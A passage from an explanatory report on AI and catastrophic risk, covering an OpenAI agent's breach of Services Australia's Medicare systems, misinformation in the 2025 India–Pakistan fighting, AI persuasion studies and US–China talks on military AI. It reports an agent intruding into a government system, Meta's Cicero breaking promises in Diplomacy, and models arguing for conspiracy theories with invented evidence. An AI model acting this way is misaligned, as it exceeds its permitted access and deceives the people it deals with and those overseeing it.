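| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs by its agents. Services Australia appears not to have noticed it on its own, since its staff began by checking whether the flaw described in the email was real. For about 12 weeks, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

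The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop ways for companies and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

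If Services Australia had read the email at once and telephoned the Prime Minister's office, it would have saved only nine of the 92 days. A law requiring companies to report a breach within three days of finding it would have saved at least 26. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented what its agent had done. Shortening that period would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents as they worked, or Services Australia to detect the intrusion.

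Even the nine days would be serious in a fast-moving emergency. If an agent had broken into a laboratory's records of dangerous pathogens, a warning could have sat in a tip-off inbox while thieves used the information. AI could help by sorting such messages as they arrive and sending urgent ones to an officer on duty. The agency would also need to staff that role at all hours and give the officer the authority to shut down a website.

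### Too much power or too little

Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could damage free societies by making the state too strong or too weak. They define AGI as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. Their argument builds on the "narrow corridor" theory of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which holds that people are free only where the state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates its people, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or provide services.

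AI could push a state towards despotism by making it practical to watch everyone. Police now review most camera footage only after someone reports a crime, but AI could examine all of it continuously and detect every minor offence. Bullock and colleagues point out that many laws are tolerable only because officials use discretion. In 2022, for example, American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. If AI also replaced the officials who apply the rules, a few people at the top could control the whole system.

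*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments have had a reason to treat people well even between elections because they needed educated workers, willing soldiers and human officials. A government that could replace those people with AI would have less reason to listen to them. It would also lose officials who might refuse a disastrous order or doubt a false warning, as Petrov did in 1983.

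Private suppliers can make excessive surveillance easier. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that companies sell much of the technology to governments and police, and that buying it can give an appearance of legitimacy to surveillance that would be outside the law if the state ran it directly. They also cite Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong courts often fail to protect rights in such programmes.

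AI could also push a state towards collapse if private groups gained more from it than the government did. People could use AI to invent false identities or hide payments in complicated financial structures, and billions of AI agents could make more transactions than regulators could track. A health agency might then be unable to find out who had ordered dangerous DNA. If the government kept failing at such tasks, citizens might turn to companies or armed groups for protection.

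Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, describes a choice between moving so slowly that criminals outpace the government and moving so fast that it builds harmful surveillance systems. A state can make both mistakes at once if its army and police adopt AI quickly while its health service does not. It could then monitor a protest in detail and still lose track of an epidemic. This is more than a theoretical possibility, because American AI contracts are concentrated in defence.

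The argument rests mainly on history and reasoning, and Bullock and colleagues do not estimate how likely either outcome is. A country's place in the corridor is also hard to measure. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to score countries and largely reproduced the categories in Acemoglu and Robinson's book. This is weak confirmation, because language models may have learned those categories from the book or from discussions of it. The paper also says state power in Congo peaked under Mobutu and then collapsed around independence in 1960, but Mobutu did not seize lasting power until 1965.

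### Whether more capable states are safer

Evidence from Covid-19 is mixed on whether more capable governments handle catastrophes better. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness and Britain second, but both then had more deaths per person than many countries ranked far below them. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, though countries with more trust and less corruption had fewer infections. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, found that countries with higher scores did have fewer excess deaths once they allowed for differences in age and for unreported deaths.

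States capable of preventing catastrophes can also create the risk of them. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide, and it went on to donate more than a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that the country had also produced tonnes of smallpox as a weapon. Both projects required scientists, factories and a government able to direct them for decades.

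Under the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, if a government used AI to halve the chance that its response to a pandemic failed, but also ran a weapons programme that more than doubled the chance of a pandemic starting, the risk of a global catastrophe would rise.

A powerful government can also suppress warnings. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, the KGB seized medical records, and no Russian leader admitted the military's role until 1992. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang on 3 January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new illness. Less than three weeks later, the government locked down the city of 11 million people. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its restrictions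 a week earlier.

Leaders who punish people for reporting bad news can also end up misinformed themselves. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, and the government took grain from villages that were already starving. Tens of millions of people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a free press and competitive elections help to prevent famine because they expose such failures and hold leaders accountable for them.

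AI could have helped Chinese leaders see through the false reports, for example by estimating harvests from satellite images. But it could also help a government find a doctor like Li within minutes of his first message. A country can make such suppression harder by letting universities and hospitals test for new diseases themselves and publish the results without asking permission.

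## Public information and trust during a crisis

Even a prompt and honest warning helps only if the people who have to act on it believe it. Those people can be most of the population in a pandemic, but may be only a few leaders and advisers on each side in a nuclear crisis. Deflecting an asteroid needs almost no public cooperation. NASA changed the orbit of the small asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, and the mission's success did not depend on whether the public believed it was real.

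In a pandemic, a small change in public belief can determine whether an outbreak grows. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and a vaccine stops 90% of the people who take it from catching or spreading the disease. If 76% of people take it, each infected person infects 3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.76), or 0.95 others, and the outbreak shrinks. If 71% take it, each infects 1.08 others and the outbreak grows. A five-point drop is plausible. In a 2020 experiment in Britain and the United States, Sahil Loomba and colleagues found that false claims about Covid-19 vaccines reduced by about six percentage points the share of people who would definitely accept one, though the experiment measured intentions, not vaccinations.

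A false report could worsen a nuclear crisis by deceiving just one person. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a fabricated news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack by writing on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false. The story did not require AI to produce, and it shows that public reports can mislead leaders just as faulty warning systems can.

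### Fabricated material in the India–Pakistan fighting

AI makes it easy to fake photographs, voices and videos. Many such fakes circulated in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days after a terrorist attack in Kashmir.

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts about the conflict. Old or unrelated footage was the most common kind of false content from both countries, and people also passed off video game footage as combat. AI-generated images and videos were newer. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users.

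| What circulated | How people made it | Who spread it | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a Pakistani stadium in ruins | AI | One post had 9.6 million views | None known |
| Video of a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two jets | AI | A journalist and a news outlet, among others | None known |
| Reports that India's navy had attacked Karachi | Photograph of a 2023 naval drill, and other old footage | Several news outlets and an Indian government minister | Fear among residents |
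| Letter confirming a radiation leak in Pakistan | Forgery, alongside photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic | Several large accounts at about the same time | None known |

Some false reports frightened people. South Asian Voices describes a student in New Delhi who panicked when television channels falsely reported a strike on her home town. Neog's *A Live-Streamed Crisis* recounts that WhatsApp groups in the Indian city of Jammu filled with advice to hoard supplies, although neither food nor fuel was running short.

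According to Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war*, the Indian government responded to the many false claims by refuting more than 60 of them on a website. It also ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts and banned Pakistani YouTube channels, including news outlets, so it may have removed accurate reports along with false ones.

There is no comparable evidence about military decisions. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes exceptional levels of misinformation, yet finds that the Indian and Pakistani governments both tried to calibrate escalation and made fewer open nuclear signals than in many earlier crises. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries, and concluded that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason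 to use nuclear weapons first.

No public evidence so far shows that a fake led either government to order or call off a strike. This is only modest reassurance, because McClafferty did not interview the leaders who made the decisions, and a government has little reason to admit that a fake deceived it. False claims of victory may have made it easier to stop fighting, since McClafferty lists face-saving stories among the things that helped end the conflict. False reports of an enemy's success could make stopping harder by increasing public pressure for revenge.

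### The liar's dividend

When people know that fakes are common, a liar can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend."

AI fakes can lead even careful people to doubt a genuine video. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an army has attacked a hospital, and then you see a video of the attack. If such a video would appear in half of the cases where the attack was real and in 1% of the cases where it was not, the chance rises to 85%. If AI makes fakes so common that a video would appear in 25% of the cases without an attack, the chance rises only to 18%, and you would be right to doubt the video even if it was genuine.

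In a 2024 paper, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno reported five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on politicians who falsely call a scandal misinformation. The politicians gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly did not when it was a video. The experiments predate today's convincing AI video, so video may no longer offer the same protection against false denials.

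A case in Gabon shows how doubts about whether a video is real can add to a crisis. President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, gave a video address at the end of 2018, and some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and said the address had added to their doubts about his ability to govern. Later tests of the video found no sign of manipulation. The soldiers might have acted anyway, because Bongo really was ill.

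The liar's dividend could make it harder for one nuclear power to explain an accident to another. In March 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake and acknowledged it two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate. If tensions were higher, India might need to prove quickly that a launch was accidental, and Pakistan might assume that any recording India released was fake.

### How well AI persuades people

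AI can also hold a separate conversation with each person it is trying to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade British adults in conversations about 707 political issues. Giving the models information about each person increased their persuasiveness by less than half a percentage point on average. Telling them to use plenty of facts and evidence increased it much more, but also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

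In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including former world champions. After coaching, the debaters could match AI only when the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as theirs. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply in a few minutes.

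Changing an opinion doesn't always change what someone does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI made people much more likely to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mainly among people who already supported the cause.

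| Study and outcome | People in the study | Effect soon after the conversation | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: political opinions | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: political opinions | 6,923, including the donation experiment | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
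| The same study: donations from a £1 bonus | 2,888 of the 6,923 | 21 pence more per person | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: signing a petition | 14,779 | 12.8 and 19.7 points in two experiments | One-off action |

Most of the effect on opinions fades within a year, which matters less in a four-day conflict than in a vaccination campaign lasting many months. Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are also low-stakes actions, and these experiments did not test whether AI could persuade people to refuse a vaccine or ignore an evacuation order.

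The participants were also paid, while a real campaign has to win people's attention. If a campaign's AI moves the opinions of the people who talk to it by ten points, but only 1% of the population talks to it, average opinion moves by a tenth of a point.

### Conversations that reduce false beliefs

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in which about 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought evidence could do little to change such beliefs.

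Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the test and looked for the cause of the effect in two new experiments with 2,193 people. In the second, participants' belief in their theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, while it fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. Telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument removed about two-thirds of the effect. A single message written for each person kept an estimated 79% of the full effect, so health agencies might not need long conversations. However, only 23% of those who initially thought their theory was probably true ended up thinking it was probably false.

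AI can promote conspiracy theories about as well as it can refute them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. An immediate correction more than reversed the increase. In another experiment, an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the AI's ability to promote theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to refute them roughly intact.

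The truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. After an AI argued against a theory, the share of people who said they would publicly post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share much less, if at all. Participants only wrote mock posts, so the result still needs testing on a real social network.

### Checking claims as they spread

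Corrections have to arrive quickly. If a false post gets half of its remaining views every six hours, a correction made after 12 hours comes too late for 75% of the views, while one made after an hour comes too late for only 11%.

AI can check far more claims than people can. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. In a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But those claims were about political issues with plenty of published evidence, and in the first hours of a crisis there may be nothing reliable to search. AFP reported that during the India–Pakistan fighting, Grok, the chatbot built into X, misidentified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase. An AI checker that labels a video unverified when evidence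 is lacking would be more useful in a crisis than one that always gives an answer.

### AI forecasts

Good forecasts could help officials and the public judge how likely a war is to spread or an outbreak to grow. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

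The comparison has weaknesses. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although teams usually do better. It also suspects that AI systems copy the prediction-market prices they can see. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that no forecaster, whether superforecaster or AI system, had clearly beaten the prices that ForecastBench supplied, so this part of the test may not show much about either group's independent judgement.

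Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a more recent comparison, from January to April 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a yes-or-no question, that lead is equivalent to the professionals giving the correct answer a 60.8% chance when the bots give it 60%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, equivalent to 73% against 60%. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the 2026 comparison.

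These contests mostly ask whether something will happen within months. They provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of nuclear war or a new pandemic, because such events are too rare to test forecasts against. A public forecast can also affect whether the event happens. If a government announced a 70% chance of a fuel shortage, drivers might fill their tanks and cause one.

### Whether demand or supply limits misinformation

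Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. False content was already plentiful, and most people saw little of it because they did not seek it out. If demand limits how much false content people see, producing more has little effect. Nir Grinberg and colleagues had found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 American election.

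Much of the evidence from India and Pakistan supports them. People who wanted proof of a victory had plenty of old footage and didn't need AI. Khan and colleagues quote an Indian account with more than 460,000 followers that urged readers to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* quotes Jency Jacob, managing editor of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, who thought official images of the strikes "satisfied" Indian audiences, so they felt less need to invent evidence. But he also reported a surge of misinformation on 7 May, so prompt official evidence was not enough to stop it.

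Accurate but misleading stories can also do more harm than fakes. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that unflagged vaccine-sceptical posts on Facebook reduced Americans' intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as misinformation flagged by fact-checkers did. Many of the unflagged posts came from mainstream news outlets and reached far more people than the flagged ones. One widely read story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination, though nobody had shown that the vaccine caused the death.

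The sceptics' argument is weaker for chatbots. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the participants were unsure what to believe, and an AI still moved many of them towards a false theory. Outside a paid study, a propagandist would struggle to get such people to listen for ten minutes. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and in an emergency many will ask them what is happening. A company that wanted to mislead these users, or a government that could force it to, would already have their attention.

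Whether that would work depends partly on the model. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

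## International cooperation on catastrophic risks

Even a country with a capable government and well-informed citizens depends on other countries for its safety. A pathogen that escapes in one country can reach others within weeks, and no country can end an arms race alone. Rivalry over AI can make cooperation harder, but shared worry about AI has given rival governments a new subject for talks.

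### How rivalry over AI can harm other agreements

Presidents meet rarely and have little time, so a dispute over AI can take the place of another subject. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, they had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss as well as AI. Their meeting that day with Vladimir Putin, partly about nuclear weapons, lasted 90 minutes (Cole, 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*). Nobody has shown that AI kept another danger off the agenda, and the Iran war probably took more of the leaders' attention than AI did.

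Rivalry also makes governments more secretive. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* gives a Chinese view of how Washington has pursued its aim of "winning the AI race", by tightening export controls, screening more foreign investment and restricting technology transfers. Such restrictions can spread to research on other dangers. The United States and China had cooperated on science, including public health, under a 1979 agreement that lapsed in August 2024. The version they signed that December covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI. A joint project using AI to study bird flu might therefore fall outside the agreement.

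Governments can also link AI to unrelated disputes. In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 AI chip to China was part of a deal on rare earths, metals used in wind turbines and electric cars. A dispute over chips could therefore slow the shift to clean energy.

Rivals made cooperation on one issue depend on disputes over others long before AI. In July 2024, China ended talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026). Russia has made a change in American support for Ukraine a condition for progress on nuclear risks, according to NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026). Rivals can still cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to eradicate smallpox while each was building thousands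 of nuclear weapons.

### The commitment problem

Rivalry over AI would do far more harm if it led to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful bargain would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that a state gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use it later. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

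Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of five periods, such as the income from a disputed territory. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it from then on, and the war costs each side 0.1. The weakening state has a 50% chance of winning today but only a 20% chance from the next period onwards. Fighting now gives it, on average,

0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4

The most its rival can offer today is the whole of the first period's income, which is 1. In the next period, the rival has to offer only as much as the weakening state could expect from fighting then. Peace is therefore worth at most

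1 + (0.2 × 4 − 0.1) = 1.7

So the weakening state attacks, although both sides could do better. War gives each of them 2.4 on average, while an even split would give each 2.5. To deliver that split, the rising state would have to hand over at least 1.5 during the last four periods, though by then 0.7 would be enough to prevent a war. Both sides know that nobody can force it to keep a promise to hand over the larger amount.

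### Whether AI shifts power fast enough

The result depends on how fast power shifts, how long the future is and how much a war costs.

| Change to the example | Value of war today | Best available peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.7 | War |
| Chance of winning falls to 40%, not 20% | 2.4 | 2.5 | Peace |
| Chance falls to 20% in four equal steps, one per period | 2.4 | 2.6 | Peace |
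| Chance falls to 45% | 2.4 | 2.7 | Peace |
| Chance falls to 45%, with 20 periods instead of five | 9.9 | 9.45 | War |
| War costs each side 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | War |
| War costs each side 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Peace |

In a five-period model, the weakening state attacks only if its chance of winning drops below 37.5% in a single step. With more periods, smaller drops become dangerous, because the winner of a war today would keep the prize for longer.

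AI models are improving quickly, but a better model doesn't immediately give a country a stronger army. Perry World House (2026), a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that how fast AI improves matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it, and that they absorb it slowly. If so, a shift in power caused by AI would look more like the gradual decline in the table, which does not lead to war. Hacking is a likely exception, because armed forces can use new software almost as soon as they have it.

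But leaders act on their expectations, and they may expect a much faster shift. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that China's chip industry is probably many years behind and that American AI companies need to keep their lead (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A Chinese leader who agreed about chips and believed that the best AI would decide future wars might see China as the weakening state. Zhao argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape nuclear relations between the two countries.

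Leaders who expect to lose an advantage do not always attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build its own. Some Americans called for a war before that happened, but their government did not start one. The model leaves out the moral and political concerns that may have held it back.

A state can also try to slow a rival's rise without fighting. The United States does this by limiting chip exports, but these limits add to the distrust that makes other agreements harder.

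### Whether nuclear deterrence removes the incentive

In the example, moderately raising the cost of war does not prevent war. A cost of 0.5 makes fighting today less attractive, but it also makes the rising state's rival more reluctant to fight tomorrow, so the rising state can offer less then. Peace becomes the better choice only when the cost passes 1.5.

Nuclear retaliation would cost far more than that. If its cost were 50, ten times the value of everything in dispute, a 3% chance that the war would turn nuclear would raise the expected cost to 1.6, enough to deter the attack. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) finds it hard to imagine a rational decision to begin a nuclear war, but he lists several reasons why a leader might still use nuclear weapons first, such as stopping an adversary from gaining a dangerous capability.

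States without nuclear weapons cannot deter attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation. Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States and Israel attacked its nuclear facilities.

Nuclear powers could also act against each other's AI without going to war. Nuclear deterrence removes most of the incentive to attack a nuclear power openly, but much less of the incentive to attack it covertly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project, for example by hacking its data centres, before the project could make the rival dominant, and that the threat of sabotage would restrain the AI race. But sabotage could also start a war that neither side wanted if the victim mistook it for the start of a larger attack.

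Expectations about AI can also delay a treaty without causing any conflict. Suppose a treaty would produce 1 unit of benefits a year for the next ten years. If two countries sign today and split the benefits evenly, each gets 5 units. If each expects progress in AI to let it get 60% of the remaining 9 units next year, each expects 5.4 from waiting. Both therefore wait and lose a year of benefits, even though they cannot both get 60%.

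### AI as a negotiator and mediator

AI could help governments find terms that both sides would accept. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on political questions that divide people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion. The AI drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one likely to have the widest support. The members criticised that statement and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

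That advantage is small, and the competition was weak because the human mediators were other participants, not trained diplomats. The groups also had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas a diplomat may understand the other side perfectly and still have orders not to compromise.

A government would have good reason to distrust an AI mediator that its rival had built or could secretly instruct. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran more than 100,000 negotiations between AI agents that followed instructions written by people. Warm agents tended to reach more deals, while dominant ones tended to claim a larger share for themselves. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Peter Park and colleagues later documented cases of Cicero breaking promises to other players.

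Better mediation also cannot solve the commitment problem. In the worked example, both states know that an even split would be better than war, but they have no way to make the rising state keep its word later. AI mediators would help more with disputes in which neither side knows what the other would accept, such as a negotiation over dozens of linked clauses. AI could also make monitoring cheaper, for example by searching satellite images for new missile silos. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) include arms control among the areas in which commercial technology could improve nuclear security.

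### Worry about AI as a route to nuclear talks

In November 2026 Perry World House proposed that AI could also help by prompting governments to negotiate. Their worries about military AI have created momentum for international talks while ordinary nuclear arms control has stalled. The centre suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI. It has started a project to look for measures that both China and the United States might accept.

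China could accept a rule about how AI may be used in nuclear forces, because it would not have to give up any warheads. It has little reason to accept limits on warhead numbers, which could fix its arsenal at a fraction of the size of the American and Russian ones. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

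Perry World House also argues that an agreement would not become obsolete in months, because armed forces adopt AI slowly even if the technology changes quickly. Private companies develop most AI, which complicates agreements between governments. But the companies' testing standards are partly public, so an agreement can refer to those standards more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes joint proposals that experts from the two countries made in September. The proposals concern cases such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other was responsible. Governments would find it much harder than experts to agree on such proposals, because governments would have to carry them out.

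### Pledges to keep humans in control

The best evidence for the Perry World House argument is the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concern about AI led to this statement even though China had ended its nuclear risk talks with the United States four months earlier. The two presidents would hardly have discussed the question without AI.

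France and the United Kingdom have stated similar positions, according to Breaking Defense (2025), which suggests that the United States and China could extend their agreement to the remaining nuclear powers. AI Frontiers reports that a US defence law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions.

These pledges were easy to make because governments have little desire to give up the decision to launch. The pledges also don't limit most military uses of AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, enabling the command to analyse vast amounts of data.

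The pledges are also very hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show whether an officer or a program would order a launch. Inspectors who examined the program could learn military secrets, and engineers could change it after the inspection. A pledge can still be useful if it makes each side less afraid that the other is automating its forces.

Most countries at the United Nations have voted for some rules on military AI, but support is weaker among the countries whose cooperation matters most. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In late 2025 more than 110 countries supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia opposed it. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel,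 Russia and the United States had also refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI by February 2026. It quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

These votes were about AI, but AI does not explain all of the opposition. Nuclear powers often reject proposals about their arsenals from countries that have none, as in 2017, when they stayed out of a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

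### What the leaders put in writing in 2026

When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that they did not discuss it in depth or hold follow-up talks before the next summit. CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and to have experts from the two governments work on the details.

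At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a Chinese account. Trump told reporters that his ideas on "denuclearization" had received "a very positive response". Davenport notes that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit. Both governments wrote of a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it.

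Xi's visit to Washington in September produced firmer commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the AI commitments, which match closely, although the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Neither account defines an AI incident.

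The Shenzhen meetings in November were a stronger test because they covered both AI and nuclear weapons. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear use, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. A commander who approves 500 AI-selected targets in a minute is involved in the decision but has very little control over it.

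The three-way declaration with Putin is in writing. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI. The day before the declaration, NTI published a list of outcomes that would be useful for the meeting to produce. The table compares that list with the September list and the November declaration.

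| What NTI hoped for | What the two documents contain |
|---|---|
| A commitment by all three countries to human control of nuclear use, and senior-level talks on AI and nuclear risk | No commitment on human control; an American–Chinese AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| Fail-safe reviews by each country of its own nuclear systems | Nothing |
| Better American–Chinese crisis communication | A promise to conclude a military memorandum |
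| American–Chinese talks on announcing missile tests in advance | Nothing |
| Dialogues on strategic stability, including AI | A three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date and no mention of AI |

NTI had advised readers to keep their expectations modest but said that clear instructions to begin such dialogues would be significant. The declaration promises the dialogues but sets no date or agenda. In Cole's article, William Yang of the International Crisis Group notes that China avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations that it considers unfair.

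There is limited evidence for the Perry World House argument. Worry about AI probably led to the dialogue and the incident channel, which could help in a nuclear crisis. But the three leaders did not mention AI when they wrote directly about nuclear risk, so there is no written evidence yet that concern about AI is making wider nuclear agreements easier to reach. Disagreement over AI itself could also hinder such agreements. On the day of the Shenzhen meetings, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two presidents taking opposite positions on international AI rules.

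### Nuclear treaties without a successor

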